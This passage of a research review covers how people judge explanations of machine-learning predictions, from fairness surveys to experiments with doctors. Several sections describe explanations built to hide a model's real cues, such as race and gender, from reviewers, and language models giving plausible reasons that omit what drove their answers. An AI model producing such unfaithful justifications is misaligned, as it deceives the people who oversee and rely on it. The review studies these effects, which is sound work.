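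In the part of the sample the researchers describe most fully, 95% of respondents thought it fair to use the current charges, and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% thought it fair to use the defendant's education and behaviour at school.

The researchers then estimated how each property affects the odds that a person calls the information fair when the other properties stay the same. For the five properties just named, the result is

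odds of "fair" = c · 2.47^relevance · 1.29^cause · 1.27^reliability · 1.18^choice · 0.95^privacy

where each exponent is the person's rating and c covers everything else. Take someone who is equally likely to say "fair" or "unfair". One more point for relevance raises the chance of "fair" from 50% to 71%. One more point for choice raises it only to 54%, and one more for privacy lowers it to 49%. Of the three remaining properties, a belief that using the information would trap people in a vicious cycle reduced the odds (0.84 per point), while the two concerned with discrimination had no significant effect.

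The eight ratings predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments, which suggests that people reason from the properties to fairness in much the same way. They disagreed more about the properties, especially about what causes what. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope that better evidence on such questions could bring people's fairness judgments closer together.

This design separates the objections better than the other two, but the word "relevant" is still ambiguous. Someone who thinks nobody should suffer for a friend's crimes may call the friend's record irrelevant while believing it predicts reoffending. Albach (2021) addressed this in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, which surveyed 2,157 online workers about six kinds of decision, including loans and insurance rates. One version of the survey replaced relevance with the property "increases accuracy".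 With some exceptions, ratings of this property alone predicted fairness judgments better than any combination of the other seven properties.

The answers of Kiviat's respondents seem to contradict this, because they rejected data that were supposed to improve predictions. But they had only the company's word that the data would do so, and some wrote that they did not believe it. Kiviat did not ask how many believed the company. If most doubted it, both surveys are consistent with a public that cares mainly about accuracy. If most believed it, they must have had other objections, such as the one about lumping people together.

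Studies from 2025 have not fully separated the reasons for people's objections either. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), 91.5% of participants wanted programs that predict reoffending to use criminal history, but only 35.5% wanted them to use age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. People may reject age, sex and race because they seem irrelevant or because no one can control them, and the researchers suggest that some participants had absorbed a social norm against considering race at all.

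*I think this is fair* (2025) sorted people's comments on an AI system for credit ratings. It counted 16 participants who objected that a feature was not relevant and 12 who objected to the use of inherent human traits. But the comment it quotes as an example of the first objection begins "We shouldn't really be discriminating", so the speaker may have meant both.

In the questionnaire in *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), participants rated several objections to using a personal attribute to predict job fit or the risk of dropping out. Separate statements covered whether this use could lead to inaccurate decisions, violated their privacy, could lead to stereotyping, or was inappropriate because they had no control over the attribute. The statement about inaccuracy comes closest to measuring whether people find the attribute irrelevant, but a person can think an attribute predicts accurately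 and still find its use absurd.

### When rejecting a cue has a price

In most of these surveys, people could reject a cue without giving anything up. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 Americans about AI systems used in four settings, and made some participants choose between fairness and accuracy. In their case, the system wrongly favoured brunettes, and correcting this made its other predictions worse. The four options ranged from strong favouritism with otherwise correct predictions to no favouritism with highly incorrect ones. Most people chose one of the two options that put accuracy first, including 75% for mortgages and 78% for medical insurance.

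Hair colour is as irrelevant to a mortgage as a letter in a house number, but here it was a fault in the system and had no predictive value. The result shows that people will tolerate an irrelevant influence if removing it does enough damage. The wording may have made participants more tolerant. The researchers chose "favours" to avoid negative associations, and one participant commented that favouring a group is better than marginalising it.

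Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warn of a possible "fairness paradox", in which people condemn a pricing practice in a survey and then buy the cheaper policy that depends on it. Suppose that one customer in ten has a letter in the house number and pays €105 more because of it. If the insurer charged everyone the same and collected the same total, the other nine would each pay €10.50 more. Based on the Dutch ratings, most of those nine would probably call the surcharge unfair, but we can't tell from the ratings how many would pay €10.50 to end it.

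The surveys also do not show whether explaining the link would change people's minds. The Dutch researchers did not tell their respondents that the letter might stand in for the type of housing. They did give everyone the life insurer's reason for charging poorer people more, and the practice still scored well below neutral. Without a comparison group that had not heard the reason, the results do not show whether it helped. Earlier research on transparency about algorithms has produced mixed results. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes one study in which transparency made an algorithm seem fairer and another in which the degree of transparency made no significant difference.

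## Experiments with lay users: real but odd reasons, and plausible but false ones

The people in these surveys judged cues from a line or two of description. In an experiment, researchers can instead show people a model's predictions and the reasons for them, then ask whether they trust the model or record whether they follow its advice. Some experiments have used reasons that look odd, and others have used sensible reasons that had little or nothing to do with the prediction. Most participants were students or paid online workers with no special knowledge of the task.

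### Odd reasons for a bad model

Ribeiro and colleagues showed their wolf and husky classifier to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

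| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the model** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Mentioned snow or the background** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students were right to distrust this model, since the researchers had made it bad on purpose. But they never saw a good model, so the study does not show whether they could have told a good model from a bad one. Someone who distrusts every model whose explanations look odd would have done just as well. Being asked the same question twice may also have made some students reconsider, and there was no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations.

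In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better model. Using the messages about atheism and Christianity, they compared the original classifier, which relied on words such as "Posting", with one trained without many of the words that would not help on other texts. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0%, against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same subjects (57.3%, against 69.0%). Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion looked at up to six messages, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do best in the real world. They were good at picking the better one, although someone choosing by the held-out scores would have picked the other.

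Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words they thought it should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and repeated the process twice. Each worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, and after three rounds the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. When the researchers chose the messages to cover as many important words as possible, the workers removed about 200 words on average. Of these, 174 were each marked by at least half of the workers.

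In these messages, people's sense of relevance was a good guide to which words would fail. This is to be expected when most of the odd cues are shortcuts, such as the names of frequent posters. If many of the odd words had been stable proxies, the workers would have done harm.

### Odd reasons for the same predictions

To find out whether an odd reason lowers trust by itself, researchers have to keep the predictions the same. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, with 60 students and a simulated cat-and-dog classifier. Each student reviewed 40 photographs with the system's labels, which were right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw no explanation, some saw red boxes over parts that people use to recognise an animal, such as eyes, ears and paws, and some saw red boxes over background trees and nondescript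 patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers agreed on which ones made sense.

The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. Those who had seen the meaningless boxes expected significantly fewer correct answers than either other group. They also gave lower percentage estimates of the system's accuracy, but only the difference from the students without explanations was significant. The sensible boxes did not raise either measure above that of the students without explanations.

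The students' distrust therefore did not correspond to the errors they had seen. They could easily check whether a photograph showed a cat, and the labels were right equally often whichever boxes they saw. Their doubts about the new photographs may still have been reasonable, because a system that looks at trees might well do worse on animals in other surroundings. Their lower percentage estimates are better evidence of a mistake, if they took the question to be about the photographs they had reviewed.

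The simulated system had no model behind it, so the boxes could be neither faithful nor unfaithful.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used real models and recorded decisions as well as opinions. They asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer. All participants saw the same AI recommendations, but one group saw no explanation, and the other two each saw a different set of words highlighted.

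The highlights came from two simple models whose explanations Schoeffer and colleagues could rely on to be faithful. One model used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". They chose biographies on which both models agreed. Eight of the 14 recommendations were right, and the six mistakes all followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

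| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average fairness rating (1 to 5)** | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| **Correct decisions** | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that people who saw gendered words overrode more of the recommendations, by 4.5 percentage points. Their distrust varied with the kind of words in the explanation, but they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. The participants who thought the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%, but the ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same at every level of perceived fairness.

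This cost the participants little because the AI was not very accurate. If the AI is right in a share A of cases, and a person overrides a share *a* of its right and wrong answers alike, then

accuracy = A · (1 − a) + (1 − A) · a

In this experiment A was 8/14, or 57%, so raising *a* from 31% to 52% would lower accuracy by only three percentage points. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same increase would have lowered accuracy by 17 points.

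The extra overrides did spread the mistakes more evenly between men and women. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlights shrank the gap from 19.3 points to 9.7 by making participants more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. Job-related highlights widened the gap, although the recommendations contained the same stereotyped mistakes. So even a faithful explanation that highlights sensible cues can make people less likely to correct a biased system.

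### Sensible reasons that the model did not use

An explanation can match every answer a model gives while naming a cue that the model never uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a simple case. Let x₁ be a cue that people accept and x₂ a cue that they reject, and suppose that the two always have the same value. The model B and the explanation E are

B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

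E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, E and B never disagree. Lakkaraju and Bastani write L(E, B) for the share of cases in which E and B disagree, and call 1 − L(E, B) the *fidelity* of the explanation. Here fidelity is 100%, yet the explanation is unfaithful, because fidelity compares only the answers and not the cues that produced them. Changing x₂ while leaving x₁ alone could expose the difference, but no such case occurs in the data.

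Real cues rarely match so well. A second theorem covers the imperfect case by limiting how often the misleading explanation can disagree with the model:

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

E is now the best explanation allowed to use any cue, and E₊ uses only acceptable cues. The term ε_R is how often the model disagrees with the best alternative model that avoids the rejected cues, and ε_A is the extra disagreement from explaining that alternative using only acceptable cues. If L(E, B) is 1%, ε_R is 2% and ε_A is 1%, the misleading explanation E₊ will disagree with the model in at most 6% of cases.

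Concealment therefore works best when the acceptable cues carry nearly the same information as the rejected ones. In that case, the developer could have used a model that relied only on the acceptable cues and got almost the same answers. The cues agree less often in the invented example of wolves and huskies. The model's label always follows the snow, and anatomy points to the same label in only 78% of photographs, so an explanation based on anatomy alone would have a fidelity of 78%.

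Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people who know the subject. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail, the system under which US judges decide whether a defendant may go home before trial. The students said which of 37 pieces of information about defendants a prediction should use. They most often wanted to leave out race and gender. They most wanted to include whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether the defendant had ever failed to appear in court.

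The researchers deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students favoured. The model was a readable list of if-then rules, and it was right about 83% of the time on held-out cases. The researchers showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
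|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model itself** | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| **Explanation with both pairs of cues** | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| **Explanation with neither pair** | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| **Explanation with favoured cues only** | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The difference appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

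Adding the favoured cues did not help when race and gender were also on the list. Fürnkranz and colleagues, by contrast, had found hints that people can accept a rule with odd conditions if it also contains one convincing condition. The results probably differ because race and gender seem forbidden as well as odd, and the students' written comments show that these two cues largely decided their answers. The study is therefore a better test of how people react to forbidden cues than to irrelevant ones.

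Six other students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that people can recognize a misleading summary if they can ask their own questions, but the sample is very small.

### When sensible reasons did not persuade

In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Papenmeier varied both a classifier's accuracy and the truthfulness of its explanations. Accuracy affected trust more than transparency did. Nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, in line with the results for cats and dogs, but meaningful explanations did not lead people to trust a bad classifier. But the meaningful explanations seem to have been the truthful ones, and if so, the result is little evidence of how people respond to explanations that are sensible but false.

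Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested what they call *bogus explanations*, which sound fairly plausible but have nothing to do with how the system works. They asked 80 people to decide whether each of ten old songs had finished first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants could read the lyrics and listen to 20 seconds of music. After answering, they saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half of them also saw an explanation of each prediction.

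The AI was fictitious, and a program chose its predictions so that exactly half were right and about half contradicted the answer the participant had just given. To create each explanation, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for a justification.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average, with or without an explanation. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who did not. The people who saw explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 for the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

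Following this AI would usually have been a bad idea, since the two groups of participants had scored 63% and 70% before seeing its predictions. But they do not seem to have noticed that its explanations were false. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations, most found them at least somewhat plausible, and only two called them implausible. No participant mentioned that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although they all knew that the AI was supposed to have only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

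Spillner and colleagues suspect that people became attached to their answers because they had to commit to them first. If almost nobody switches in either group, an experiment of this size can't show much about whether explanations make people switch.

### Accurate information that conceals the reason

An explanation can mislead people without containing a false statement. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive, even though predicting that everyone will pass would be right for 94.8% of candidates.

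The researchers asked 83 people online to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass the exam. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about where the model came from. One group saw only this, a second also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. All of this information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The charts covered every kind of data in the records, which could easily make people think the model used all of it.

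The people who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for everyone else. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong (89.3%, compared with 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 among those who saw the least. In that group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other two groups, but nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

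The effects on perceived fairness were weaker. People who saw the least information rated the model as less fair with respect to race (3.9 out of 7) than people in the other two groups (both 4.8). Ratings for gender, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

These extras resemble the superfluous neuroscience that made bad explanations more satisfying. They were relevant to the subject but did not explain the prediction. Correll and colleagues did not show anyone the model's actual rule, so their study measures how much a developer can gain by padding an explanation, but not how much the developer would have lost by giving the real one.

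### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the models' explanations of their own answers are "plausible by default" because of how developers train the models. The models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then adjust them using people's judgments of their answers, which rewards explanations that sound coherent. Neither step checks whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

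Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model that was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. The model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could certainly take one. When the researchers swapped the two options, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. The position of the option apparently affected the answer more than anything about football did, but neither explanation mentioned it.

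They also imagine a model that predicts epilepsy. Its explanation cites blood cell counts and hormone levels, but its prediction was actually based on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor who reads this explanation has no reason to look further. The argument about training explains why sounding sensible is poor evidence that an explanation is true, but it does not show how often such explanations are false.

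*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such text affects people who cannot check an answer themselves. High-school graduates received difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

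There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument in favour of the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. Palod and colleagues define false trust as

false trust = (wrong answers that people accept) / (all answers that people accept)

The results were as follows:

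| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| **Full reasoning** | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| **Summary of the reasoning** | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| **Argument for the answer** | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

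By Palod and colleagues' own formula, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge of the subject matter. The result contradicts their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with showing no explanation.

The formula gives this result because explanations mostly made people accept more right answers. With half the answers wrong, false trust is the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by the sum of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. For the one-sided argument, that is 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. People who saw this argument accepted 13.6 percentage points more of the right answers and 3.8 points more of the wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 3.8-point difference is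 roughly four judgments. The full reasoning did not increase acceptance of wrong answers.

The two-sided arguments did best. Only they clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, and people still accepted more of the right answers than they did without an explanation. The difference is again only a few judgments, but it makes sense that people are less easily misled when they also see a case against the answer.

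The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, the highest rate, and 56.5% of the full reasoning, the lowest. DeepSeek R1 produced the full reasoning on the way to its answer, while a different model wrote the arguments afterward to defend that answer. The full reasoning may not describe R1's process faithfully either, but the arguments could have done so only by luck.

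Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they did not. Their impression was only a weak guide to accuracy. The study's figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when people found the reasoning helpful, and about 56% when they did not. This difference was too small to justify such a large gap in acceptance. Accepting an answer may also have made the reasoning seem more helpful, because participants rated the reasoning after deciding whether the answer was right.

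### Whether people reward concealment

Only Lakkaraju and Bastani compared the real cues with a misleading explanation of the same model. Showing the real cues removed almost all of the students' trust in the developer's model, and leaving out two of them restored most of it. The students had good grounds for rejecting the model when they saw how it worked, but they were mistaken to accept the misleading explanation. With cats and dogs, by contrast, people marked systems down for odd reasons even though those systems were just as accurate as the others.

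If people judge models by how sensible the explanations sound, developers have a motive to tidy them up, and this makes a sensible explanation less informative. Take the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious fault. An odd cue appears in 120 of the faulty models and 80 of the sound ones. What people can learn from an explanation then depends on who conceals odd cues:

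| Who conceals odd cues | Faulty models among those that look odd | Faulty models among those that look sensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| **Half of the developers with an odd cue** | 60 of 100 (60%) | 140 of 900 (16%) |
| **Only developers of faulty models** | 0 of 80 (0%) | 200 of 920 (22%) |

In the last case, someone who rejects every model with an odd explanation rejects 80 sound models and accepts all 200 faulty ones. Real developers would not fall into such clear groups, and many do not know their model has a fault, but those who do know have the most to gain from hiding it.

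Studies differ on how easily a sensible reason persuades people. Lakkaraju and Bastani found a huge effect and Spillner and colleagues found none, but their participants were in very different positions. The law students had to judge a whole model from a page of rules, without seeing it handle any defendants, so they had almost nothing but the cues to go on. The people judging songs had already formed their own opinions. This fits Papenmeier's finding that accuracy matters more than explanations, since people who can see how well a classifier performs need its reasons less. The cats and dogs experiment is an exception, because odd boxes lowered the students' estimates even though they could check every label.

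The studies also measured different things. The law students only said whether they would deploy a model, and Ribeiro and colleagues and Nourani and colleagues asked for opinions about how well a system would work. Where researchers recorded both attitudes and decisions, the two did not always agree. Papenmeier found that the trust people reported did not match the trust they showed, and the Eurovision participants who saw explanations reported more trust but did not follow the AI more often. Attitudes did predict behaviour in the biographies study, where people who thought the system unfair overrode it more.

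None of these participants had more than a few dollars at stake, and several of the systems were simulations. A bigger problem may be that people do not always read the explanations they are shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study in which many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. When an explanation has no effect, participants may have seen through it or skipped it. Spillner and colleagues checked how long their participants took and found no sign that they had ignored the explanations.

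## Experiments with doctors and other experts

Doctors and loan officers know more about their work than online volunteers do, so they may be better at noticing when a model relies on a cue that will fail. Their knowledge could also mislead them if it makes them reject a sound model because its reasons seem strange, or accept a false explanation because it highlights the right organ. Researchers have asked experts to rate models and rules, and have also recorded what experts decide when shown a model's prediction.

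### Doctors rating hypothetical models

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. The classifiers had to tell male monarch butterflies from females, monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. For each task, participants classified four images themselves. After classifying each image, they saw an explanation of a model's answer and chose one of five responses, from "recommend the model" (scored 2) to "reject the model" (scored −2). The researchers told them that a different model had classified each image and that every model was 97% accurate.

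Each explanation consisted of a heat map and an *F-score*. The heat map was either plausible, highlighting the part of the image that an expert would look at, or implausible, highlighting an irrelevant part. The F-score is Han and colleagues' measure of faithfulness:

F = (1/N) · Σ 1[ |g(zᵢ) − f(zᵢ)| < δ ]

Here f is the model, g is a simple stand-in for it (such as the weighted sum that LIME fits), and the zᵢ are N altered copies of the image. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs differ by less than δ, and 0 otherwise. An F-score of 0.95 means the explanation matches the model on 95% of the altered copies. This measure resembles Lakkaraju and Bastani's fidelity, but altering parts of the image separately makes it harder to mistake a wrong cue for the right one.

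The models in this experiment did not exist. Han and colleagues drew the heat maps by hand in Adobe Illustrator and assigned each explanation a very high or very low F-score, such as 0.95 or 0.05.

They also controlled who counted as an expert. They taught the students, but not the doctors, how to tell male butterflies from female ones, and taught nobody how to read X-rays. The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised average trust, with asterisks for the differences that Han and colleagues count as significant:

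| | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Taught students, butterfly sexes | Untaught doctors, butterfly sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right place instead of wrong, high F-score** | 1.81* | 0.23 | 1.50* | −0.10 |
| **Right place instead of wrong, low F-score** | 1.11* | 0.00 | 1.05* | 0.25 |
| **High F-score instead of low, right place** | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **High F-score instead of low, wrong place** | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80* |

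On X-rays, the doctors' trust was 1.81 points lower when a faithful explanation highlighted the wrong place, enough to move a rating from "recommend" to nearly "neutral". This reaction is partly reasonable, because a model that uses areas outside the lungs may be relying on a shortcut, and 97% accuracy on familiar data would not rule that out.

Their reaction to the unfaithful explanations is harder to defend. A heat map with an F-score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the model, so which part is bright should not matter. Yet they still gave the model 1.11 fewer points when the wrong part was bright.

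Faithfulness had less effect on the doctors. A high F-score added 0.82 points when the map highlighted the right place and 0.11 when it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the first only narrowly missed the threshold, so the doctors may have given the F-score some weight when they already liked the map.

Han and colleagues misprint their significance threshold. They ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. The asterisks fit the correct figure. For instance, the doctors' 1.11 has an asterisk, and its p-value of about 0.00025 is below 0.0014 but above 0.0001.

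Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but their evidence is weak. Of the four tests of faithfulness among participants without the relevant knowledge, only one was significant, and it came from doctors looking at butterflies. The students hardly responded to the F-score on X-rays, although one wrote that they relied on it because they had no idea whether the highlighted area was correct.

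A definite idea of where to look is apparently enough to produce the "expert" pattern, which did not depend on years of training. Students who had just learned to tell male butterflies from females reacted to the maps much as doctors reacted to X-rays. When both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, maps that highlighted the wrong place lowered trust in both by 0.95 to 1.63 points.

### Rules that contradict medical knowledge

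Pazzani, whose balloon experiments showed that people learn sensible rules faster, later studied whether experts would use rules that a program had learned. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), Pazzani, Mani and Shankle used one data set on screening for dementia and another on the risk of intellectual disability. They ran their program with and without *monotonicity constraints*, which stop it from learning rules that contradict medical knowledge. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

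*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) describes the method in an earlier study that covered only dementia. Patients had taken standard tests that asked them, for example, to give the date or remember an address. Doctors usually add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold. The program instead made if-then rules from the separate answers and the patient's age, sex and education. Some of these rules reversed the expected link between errors and dementia. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

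A relationship is monotonic if raising one quantity always pushes the likelihood of a diagnosis in the same direction. The user declares such relationships before the program starts. Suppose *e* is the number of errors in recalling the address, and more errors can only make impairment more likely. The program may then use

*e* < *t* in rules for "normal", and *e* > *t* in rules for "impaired"

with any threshold *t*, and it discards the reversed conditions without considering how well they fit the data.

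Accuracy averaged 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them over 50 random divisions of the records. Unconstrained rule sets averaged 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of which contradicted medical knowledge. Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why removing these conditions did not reduce accuracy. The program chooses the later conditions in a rule using only the patients who met the earlier ones, and small groups are more likely to produce chance patterns. Several conditions were also often about equally informative, so the program could replace a backwards one with a sensible one, as in the Rashomon argument.

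When the researchers reversed all the constraints, forcing the program to treat errors as signs of health, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. The fall was significant, but a developer who saw only that score would be unlikely to guess that the constraints were reversed.

Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow 16 sets of rules of each kind. The constraints raised the average rating from 3.25 to 5.56 for one neurologist and from 0.25 to 2.38 for the other. For both, the ratings correlated more strongly with the number of contradictions (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.62) than with the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02).

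The neurologist who gave the higher ratings had worked on the project for about a year and knew its purpose. The other had no connection with it. A score of 2.38 is still close to a refusal, perhaps partly because the constraints control only the direction of a condition. One constrained set of rules that Pazzani and colleagues give as an example classifies everyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever their answers.

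The constraints also block surprising conditions, no matter how strongly the data support them. Pazzani and colleagues planned to soften the constraints so that the program could use a surprising condition if no condition that met the constraints was informative enough.

### Diagnosing patients with a biased model

Ratings do not show how doctors diagnose patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause in each case.

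Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The models gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. The Hospitalist reports that 226 randomly chosen clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps, which appeared whenever a score was above 50.

The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes three biased models. One always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD if the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw scores from only one biased model, and the standard model scored the other two diseases. The researchers expected the biased scores to reduce accuracy and the heat maps to partly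 offset this.

Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, about a fifth. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

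The heat maps exposed the irrelevant cue. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map for a patient without pneumonia, with the bright areas outside the lungs. The model had learned to predict age and was responding to features such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map represents as well as the map itself.

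A heat map shows where in the image something mattered, but not which property mattered there. The clinician has to notice that the map highlights the bones, work out that bones can reveal age, and conclude that the model is using age as a substitute for signs of pneumonia. The filter was probably even harder to detect, because a change to the whole image, like Adebayo and colleagues' blurred background, gives a map no clear shape to highlight.

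Two of the biases were also more plausible than using snow to identify a wolf, because pneumonia is more common in old people and obesity is a risk factor for heart failure. A clinician who read the map correctly could have thought the model was using a sensible cue, when in fact that cue determined the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a written caption such as "high score because of the patient's age", which would have shown whether the clinicians missed the cue or saw it and did not mind.

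### Later experiments with clinicians

In other experiments, too, heat maps added little to a model that was usually right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency heat map. The second increase was not significant, and because the maps were always shown last, seeing the same scan again could also explain it.

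*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a more favourable result from a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which saliency maps raised radiologists' accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Experts who saw the maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This is consistent with Jabbour's findings, since a model that makes occasional errors is different from one that makes the same error for a whole group of patients.

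In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each type of explanation, and about half trusted the wrong ones. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format, a box around the suspicious area with a written report, still led to 32% false diagnoses and 20% partly false ones.

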